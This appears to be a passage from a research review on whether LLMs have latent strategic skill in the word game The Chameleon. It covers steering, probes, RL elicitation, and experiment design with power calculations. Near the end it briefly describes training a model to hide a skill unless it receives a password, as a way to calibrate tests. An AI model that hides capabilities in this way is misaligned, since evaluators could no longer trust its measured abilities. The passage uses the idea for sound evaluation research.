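Donoway and colleagues overstate this point when they write that a label's mutual information with the rule can exceed the label's own entropy, which is impossible. A surprising "yes" can carry 3 bits, but a yes-or-no answer carries at most 1 bit on average, so identifying one of eight equally likely rules takes at least three such answers on average. Longer answers can carry much more, so a single worked example may be enough to identify the rule.

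Learning the answer format can be mistaken for eliciting a latent capability. A model quickly learns to begin with "The answer is", and its loss drops sharply before it has learned anything about the task. Donoway and colleagues therefore recommend scoring only the answer itself.

They report that the signatures held for arithmetic and reasoning tasks in Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models of several sizes. *Bits That Count*, the companion study, finds that a few bits in a single example can sometimes unlock a large share of a model's best performance. In the most convincing test, the researchers deliberately created a latent skill. After they taught a model a skill such as multiplication in one notation, training it on a task that depended on that skill changed from teaching to eliciting, and the information required fell by a factor of 10 to 100.

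They also compared the EDL with the number of trained parameters. When only a small set of parameters could change, performance began to suffer at about 0.01 to 0.1 bits per parameter for eliciting and at more than 1 bit per parameter for teaching. Each bit therefore needs about 10 to 100 parameters for eliciting, but one or fewer for teaching. Eliciting still needs fewer parameters overall because it involves so few bits.

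EDL would be hard to use in The Chameleon, because it needs a correct answer for each example and many different clues can be good. We could train a model to predict an expert's clues, but it would lose points for predicting "Fries" where the expert said "Bun". Donoway and colleagues also say they would have to extend the method to cover reinforcement learning, which most training in games uses.

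A low EDL also does not identify the skill, because a model could learn to be vaguer from very few examples and still be unable to judge how vague to be.

### What can a model reach in a limited number of tries?

Reinforcement learning rewards a model for its successful attempts, so the model has to produce some successes before it can learn from them. Researchers disagree about whether this training adds abilities or only makes the model use its existing ones more reliably. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (Li and Liu, 2026) uses free energy, an idea from physics, to separate the two.

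Let $p_0(y)$ be the probability that the original model gives response $y$, and let $R(y)$ be the reward. Reinforcement learning often looks for new probabilities $q$ that earn a high reward without moving far from the original ones. It maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_q[R(y)]-\beta\,KL(q\,\|\,p_0),$$

where a larger $\beta$ keeps the model closer to where it started. The solution is

$$q^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,p_0(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta},$$

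with $Z$ chosen so that the probabilities add up to one. Training multiplies each original probability by a factor that depends on the reward. It can't do anything for a response that the original model never gives.

Such reweighting can turn a model that almost always fails into one that almost always succeeds, without adding any new responses. Suppose a model gives a good clue 1% of the time and an obvious one 99% of the time, and the good clue scores one point more. Training raises the share of good clues to 2.7% with $\beta=1$, to 60% with $\beta=0.2$, and to 99.6% with $\beta=0.1$.

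Li and Liu show that training on demonstrations has the same form as training on a reward, with the demonstrations in place of the reward. Whether a skill is new therefore doesn't depend on whether the model was trained by reinforcement learning or by imitation. A model can learn something new by imitating good enough examples, and reinforcement learning may only strengthen behavior the model already had.

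Li and Liu recognise that the formula is a weak test. A language model gives almost every possible text some tiny probability, so nearly any change counts as reweighting. They therefore consider only accessible responses, which are those the model can produce in practice with a finite budget for sampling and search. They call training elicitation when it makes accessible behaviour more likely, and creation when it makes new behaviour accessible. They distinguish four situations.

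| Location of the behaviour | What the original model does | What training has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Basin | Produces it in most attempts | Make it more consistent |
| Tail | Produces it rarely, but often enough to find by repeated sampling | Select and reinforce the successes |
| Behind a barrier | Rarely gets through the unlikely steps that lead to it | Change how attempts arise, for instance with search, tools or rewards for single steps |
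| Unsupported | Never produces it | Provide new information |

Basins and tails belong to elicitation. Creation begins with the barriers.

Researchers look for behaviour in the tail with a measure called pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, then

$$\text{pass@}k=1-(1-p)^k.$$

If each attempt has a $p=1\%$ chance of success, at least one success occurs about 10% of the time in ten attempts, 63% of the time in 100, and almost always in 1,000. The same skill could therefore look absent to one tester and latent to another with more computing power. Li and Liu give no number of attempts at which a behaviour becomes accessible. They say the number depends on the model, the sampling method and the budget. This is reasonable, but it means that any claim about a latent skill should include all three.

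Pass@k can reveal differences between a model before and after reinforcement learning that first-attempt accuracy does not show. Suppose the original model has a 10% chance of solving each problem in a set on any attempt, while the trained model always solves 70% of the problems and never solves the rest. The trained model leads 70% to 10% on the first attempt. With 12 or more attempts per problem, the original model solves more, and with 50 it solves 99.5%. Training here made the model more reliable but reduced the range of problems it could solve. If the trained model had instead solved problems that the original failed in thousands of attempts, a better explanation would be that training created a new capability.

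Morris and colleagues' experiment gives some support to the view that reinforcement learning mainly brings out existing abilities, at least in mathematics. With 13 trained parameters, reinforcement learning reached 91% on GSM8K, while imitating written solutions reached 83%. They attribute the difference to the information each method provides. A written solution contains many irrelevant details that the model has to absorb, while a right-or-wrong reward contains at most one bit, all of it about success. An update of 13 parameters could hardly contain a new method, so reinforcement learning probably succeeded here by selecting something the model could already do.

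The argument that reinforcement learning can create skills is that people can often check an answer they couldn't have written, so training may find strategies that nobody has demonstrated. Li and Liu agree that this can happen, but they attribute it to the search, tools or interaction that generate new attempts, and regard the reward as only one part of the system. They also argue that beating ordinary imitation proves little, because the imitator may never have seen the rare successes. A fairer comparison would train the imitator on the original model's own successful attempts. In *SPIRAL*, where self-play did better than imitating a larger model's games, that would mean imitating the original model's winning games.

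Repeated training makes it harder to separate behaviour that is rare (a tail) from behaviour that is inaccessible (a barrier). Suppose a plan has five steps, and the original model gets each one right 10% of the time. It completes the plan about once in 100,000 attempts, which most testers would call out of reach. Training that rewards single steps can make each step reliable in turn, until the model completes the plan almost every time. Each round only reweights behaviour that the current model already shows, but the full plan was effectively inaccessible to the original model. Self-play may work like this, since each round starts from the latest version of the model. If so, we would have to say that training created the skill, even though each round only elicited existing behaviour.

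For a game, pass@k also leaves out the hardest part, which is recognising a good clue. In mathematics, a checker can pick the correct answer out of 1,000 attempts, but a player gives only one clue and has no checker. Among 1,000 clues for Burger King, a model would surely produce some as good as "Bun", but so might a program that draws food words at random.

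## Which experiments would tell latent from absent strategic skill?

A useful experiment must give different results for a model that can judge how vague a clue should be and a model that only becomes vaguer when pushed. Probing and steering alone don't do this, because both can give false positives and false negatives.

### What a probe can learn by itself

A probe may succeed because it has learned the task, even if the hidden states don't contain the answer in any useful form. To check for this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes to predict each word's part of speech from a language model's hidden states. They then gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and trained the same kinds of probe to predict those labels, which a probe can get right only by memorising them.

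A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real labels and 71.2% on the random ones. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%. Because it learned the random labels almost as well as the real ones, its success with the real labels is weak evidence about the language model. Hewitt and Liang call the gap between the two scores selectivity. The linear probe's much larger gap supports Sobotka and colleagues' decision to use linear probes.

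The probe most relevant to concealment would estimate, just before a player speaks, how likely the chameleon is to name the secret after hearing the clue. No study of The Chameleon discussed so far includes this probe. The labels are easy to collect, because the experimenter can show each clue to a chameleon and record its guess.

This probe would also need a control, because first speakers leak more than later ones and a probe could score well from the speaking order alone. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) addressed a similar problem. Its probes predicted whether copying a hidden state from a model's written reasoning would succeed, and success depended on where in the reasoning the state came from. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. All 50 real probes in the main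 analysis beat their controls. In The Chameleon, the experimenter could shuffle the labels among games with the same secret word and speaking position.

Even a selective probe shows only that the information is there, not that the model uses it.

### What steering can produce by itself

Steering shows that a change inside a model can alter its output, but the model may never make that change in normal use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) demonstrated this problem for patching, which copies part of a hidden state from one run of a model into another run.

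Suppose a hidden state consists of two numbers. The first is 1 for one prompt and −1 for another, but no later layer reads it. Changing the second number would change the answer, but it is 0 for both prompts. Copying either number from the first prompt's run to the second's therefore leaves the answer the same. But if we copy only the component along the diagonal between the two axes, the state moves from (−1, 0) to (0, 1), and the answer changes because the second number is now 1. The diagonal then seems to carry the fact that distinguishes the prompts, even though the model was not using that fact.

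Makelov and colleagues found examples of this illusion in real language models. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, replied that the definition of an illusion also rules out good explanations, and that the examples came from how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their interventions. The Chameleon experiment is probably less prone to such illusions, because Karabag and colleagues built their vector from differences between real hidden states instead of searching for whatever changed the output most. They also added it to the main stream of hidden states between layers, where Makelov and colleagues consider illusions less likely.

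The strength of the steering is more worrying, because Llama's clues became concealing only at a strength far beyond its whole range of instructed levels. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) found that several common interventions, including one based on average differences, moved hidden states outside their natural range. This is harmless if the deviation doesn't affect later layers, but it can also activate pathways that the model doesn't normally use.

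Karabag and colleagues recorded hidden states at all ten instructed levels, so they could try gentler steering by moving a default state only as far as the average for level 1. They could also steer through the averages from level to level instead of in a straight line. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026), paths that followed the natural states gave more natural outputs than straight ones on questions such as what day comes four days after Monday. If concealment appears only well beyond level 1, steering is probably producing something the model doesn't do by itself.

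Patching the whole state would indicate how large an effect to expect. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) point out in *Whose Effect Is It?* that this patch involves no training, so it transfers only what the network computed. In one small Qwen model, patching a single learned direction moved the answer three times as far as replacing the entire input. Most of the excess in their experiments came from training the direction to have a large effect.

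The Chameleon vector had no such training, but its strength was increased until the clues changed. Steering added concealment beyond what the instruction to play at level 1 produced, and Karabag and colleagues take this extra concealment as a sign of latent skill. By Tanyel and Ayvaz's reasoning, it could equally be an effect of the method. Copying Llama's whole hidden state at layer 40 from an instructed run into a default run would show how much concealment the model itself computes at that layer when instructed.

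### How reliable is steering?

A failed steering experiment is weak evidence that a skill is absent. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested up to 36 open-weight models on 11 simple tasks, such as giving antonyms or the capitals of countries. It used function vectors, which are supposed to replace worked examples in the prompt. With default settings, the vectors recovered at least 90% of five-example accuracy in only 20% of model-task combinations. An extensive search over settings raised this to 52%. Another method, task vectors, reached 35%. In many of the remaining cases, the model could do the task much better when it saw examples, so steering had missed an ability the model had.

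Average effects also hide a lot of variation. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, steered Llama 2 7B on 36 sets of two-choice questions about its behaviour and personality. Steering moved the model in the wrong direction on about a third of the questions, and the share ranged from 3% to 50% between sets. In The Chameleon, steering could similarly lower the second-chance ratio while making some clues more revealing. The experimenter should compare each steered clue with the unsteered clue for the same secret and the same earlier clues.

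Steering worked better when the differences between contrasting examples pointed in a similar direction. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2026) explains this by suggesting that a single straight direction is too simple for some behaviours. The same explanation would plausibly apply to strategic concealment, since the right change to a clue depends on the situation.

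Braun and colleagues also found that vectors built from 5 to 30 examples varied widely, while those built from 200 to 500 were nearly identical. The Chameleon vector came from only four games, and Karabag and colleagues could easily build a more stable one from the 700 games they recorded.

### Scoring a clue

To test judgement, we need a way to tell a well-judged clue from a merely vague one. For example, six words from the Foods card are pizza, lasagna, burger, taco, sushi and dumplings, and the secret is pizza. The first player has said "Cheese", which fits the first four words. The second player, who also knows the secret, is considering five clues.

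Suppose that every word has the same number of suitable clues and that players choose among them at random. A chameleon in the second seat would have to pick one of the four remaining words and give a clue for that. We can then measure how much a clue helps a fellow player by how many times likelier it is to come from someone who knows the secret than from this chameleon:

$$\text{trust}=\frac{\Pr(\text{clue}\mid\text{teammate})}{\Pr(\text{clue}\mid\text{chameleon})}=\frac{4}{\text{remaining words that the clue fits}}.$$

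The help to a chameleon sitting elsewhere is its chance of naming pizza after both clues.

| Second clue | Words it fits on the full list | Words that fit both clues | Trust | Chameleon's chance of guessing pizza |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pepperoni | 1 | 1 | 4 | 100% |
| Dough | 2 (pizza, dumplings) | 1 | 4 | 100% |
| Oven | 2 (pizza, lasagna) | 2 | 2 | 50% |
| Tomato | 4 | 4 | 1 | 25% |
| Dinner | 6 | 4 | 1 | 25% |

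Trust is always four times the chameleon's chance of guessing the secret, because both depend on how few of the remaining words the clue fits. So if the chameleon understands clues as well as the teammates do, a second clue can't raise trust without also raising the chameleon's chance, and the player can only choose how much to raise both.

Even that takes judgement, because how much a clue reveals depends on the clues before it. "Dough" and "Oven" are equally vague on their own, since each fits two words on the list. After "Cheese", "Dough" gives the secret away and "Oven" does not. If the first clue had been "Takeaway", which fits everything except lasagna, the reverse would be true. There is no reason to expect a vector that only makes words vaguer to favour the right one.

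A player can do better if the chameleon misses some connections. "Turtles" fits only pizza, the favourite food of some cartoon turtles, and a teammate who knows the secret will probably see why. Suppose the chameleon misses the link 60% of the time and then guesses among the four words that fit "Cheese". It names pizza in 40% + 60%/4 = 55% of games, so "Turtles" earns twice as much trust as "Oven" for nearly the same leak. The best clue therefore depends on how often the chameleon misses the link. If it misses only 5% of the time, the leak from "Turtles" rises to 96%, and "Oven" looks much safer.

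Real associations vary in strength, so an experiment would replace the counts with probabilities from two simulated listeners, as in Avsian and Heck's benchmark. It would also need to give both listeners the earlier clues, which that benchmark leaves out.

### Tests for The Chameleon

The last column of the table covers Karabag and colleagues' experiments and Sobotka and colleagues' follow-up.

| Test | Result if the model can judge its clues | Result if steering only makes words vaguer | Run so far? |
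|---|---|---|---|
| Many steering strengths | At some strength, the team wins more often than a silent one | Better secrecy always costs recognition, and no strength beats silence | One strength per model |
| Other vectors | The game vector beats the others at the same level of secrecy | A vector for vaguer words works as well | No |
| Different earlier clues and guessers | The choice of clue changes to suit them | Clues are equally vague whatever the situation | Partly |
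| Choosing among many sampled clues | The model picks good ones more often than chance | Good clues turn up, but the model can't pick them out | No |
| Training on a few examples | Gains carry over to new categories and games | Clues become vaguer, and votes get worse | No |

For the first test, the chameleon should guess the secret in every game, even when the vote misses it. This gives many more guesses and removes the bias of looking only at chameleons who were easy to catch. We can then plot how often the team catches the chameleon against how often the chameleon guesses wrong, with one point for each strength. A silent team catches the chameleon 25% of the time, and the chameleon guesses wrong 94% of the time.

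A win rate above 23% would show that giving clues works better than staying silent. It would not quite prove that the model is using judgement, because a fixed, moderate level of vagueness might be enough, as in the earlier toy calculation where the best clue always fitted four words.

The experimenter should also try several layers, because *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) found that the best layer for steering varied with both the model and the behaviour. Steering worked best at about 35% to 52% of the depth of two Llama models and a Mistral model, but at 63% to 70% in Qwen2.5. Layer 40 was therefore a sensible choice for both Llama 3.1 70B, where it is about halfway through the model, and Qwen3 32B, where it is 63% of the way through.

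Testing many steering strengths makes it more likely that one will appear to work by chance. If steering did nothing and Llama had a 6% chance of winning each game, the best of ten strengths would still win at least 11 of 100 games about a third of the time. The experimenter therefore has to choose the strength on one set of games and confirm the result on another.

### Which vectors make a fair comparison?

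Karabag and colleagues used a higher temperature as their control, which changes how the model picks words but not its hidden states. Adding random vectors would be a closer match to steering. In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) argue that random and real vectors should have the same overall effect on the model, even if their lengths then differ. They scale each vector until it changes the next-word probabilities on unrelated text by a fixed amount.

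A vector meant to make Qwen3 14B less sycophantic shifted the model's preference between two answers by 4.23 on the study's scale, more than any of 320 random vectors did. But one random vector in 20 had an effect above 2.35, more than half as large. A random vector might likewise produce a good part of the concealment measured in The Chameleon.

As a harder control, Luo and colleagues rebuilt the vector from the same pairs of examples after randomly choosing which example in each pair counted as positive. Four of the 320 resulting vectors beat the real one, so it missed the strict threshold the team had set in advance. But all four pointed in nearly the same direction as the real vector, so they were partly copies of it.

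With only four games, the Chameleon vector could hardly pass this control. If each game counts as one pair, there are only 16 combinations of swaps, so even the best possible result would occur by chance one time in 16. A few dozen games would solve this.

The most informative comparison is with a vector for vaguer words, built from a task without opponents. We could ask the model for a word closely related to "umbrella", then for one loosely related to it, and repeat this for a few hundred nouns. The vector would be the difference between the average hidden states for the two kinds of request, so it would contain nothing about secrets or suspicion. We would then adjust the strengths of this vector and the game vector until the chameleon guessed the secret equally often under both, and compare how often the teams caught the chameleon. If the game vector helped teammates recognise each other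 better, it would contain something more than vagueness.

Comparing the directions of the two vectors would not be enough. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) found that vectors with quite different directions can have indistinguishable effects on behaviour. The two vectors could therefore look unrelated even if both only make wording vaguer.

### Does the model adapt, and can it choose?

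Later clues reveal less, but that alone doesn't show that players adapt to earlier ones. A better test keeps the secret and the speaking position the same and changes only the earlier clue. A player with good judgement should prefer "Oven" to "Dough" after "Cheese", but "Dough" to "Oven" after "Takeaway". A few hundred such comparisons, with the options shown in both orders, would show whether the model considers what the chameleon already knows.

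The same method can test whether players adapt to different guessers. GPT-5 replaced the usual chameleon in some games, but the prompt didn't tell the players, so they had no reason to adapt. An experimenter could describe the chameleon as either a young child or a strong language model, or let the players see its guesses from earlier rounds. The web-search formula from the original study would make a cheap, weak guesser. If the model can use this information, it should give clues like "Turtles" more often against the weak guesser.

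To test whether the unsteered model can produce good clues, we could draw 100 clues from it in each of 100 situations and score them. A program that draws words related to the category would provide a baseline. Unlike standard pass@k, the test would then require the model itself to choose between a good clue and a bad one without seeing the scores. The bad clue must be too obvious in half the pairs and too vague in the other half, because otherwise a model could succeed by always choosing the vaguer word. About 200 pairs are enough to distinguish a model that chooses correctly 60% of the time from one that guesses.

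If the model chose well, that would mean it has the judgement but doesn't use it when it gives clues by default. If it chose at random, it could still have the judgement in a form that this question doesn't bring out, but the evidence for that would have to come from training.

These pairs would also make training easier to interpret. Measuring excess description length requires a task with correct answers, and choosing between two clues provides them, unlike an open choice of clue. We could train the model on 10, 30, 100 and 300 pairs from a few categories and measure how quickly its choices improve in new categories. We should then test it in full games of The Chameleon, Undercover and Spyfall, since choosing well between two clues is easier than producing one. Training a second copy on the same number of pairs, with the vaguer clue always marked correct, would show how much of the gain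 comes from vagueness alone.

Lyu and colleagues' training on Who's the Spy measured success only in whole rounds, so it doesn't replace this test.

We need to calibrate all these tests on models whose skills we know. One could train a model to give good clues, then teach it to hide the skill unless it receives a password, as in *The Elicitation Game*. A test that fails to find the skill in this model can't show that Llama lacks it. An untrained model that is poor at both choosing and giving clues would show whether a test reports the skill when it is absent.

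### How many games would it take?

Steering raised Llama's win rate from 6% to 11% against a copy of itself, with about 100 games in each condition. The usual formula for comparing two win rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ gives the number of games needed in each condition:

$$n\approx\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\bigl[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\bigr]}{(p_2-p_1)^2}.$$

The 1.96 sets a 5% risk of finding a difference when there is none, and the 0.84 sets an 80% chance of finding a real one. For 6% and 11% this is

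$$\frac{7.85\times(0.056+0.098)}{0.05^2}\approx 485,$$

or about 970 games in all. An experiment with 100 games in each condition would detect such a rise only about one time in four. For the smaller rise against GPT-5, from 5% to 7%, it would take about 2,200 games in each condition.

Using the same secret words, seats and speaking orders in both conditions would reduce the number of games needed. If the steered team also won half of the deals that the unsteered team won, about 345 matched pairs of games would be enough to detect the rise in win rate from 6% to 11%.

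Beating silence is easier to test because the silent team's 23% win rate comes from a formula, not from games. If a steered team's true win rate were 30%, about 300 games would usually be enough to show that it was better than silent. Most of the other tests need only a clue and two simulated listeners, so a research group could run them first, then play full games only with the vectors and prompts that pass.
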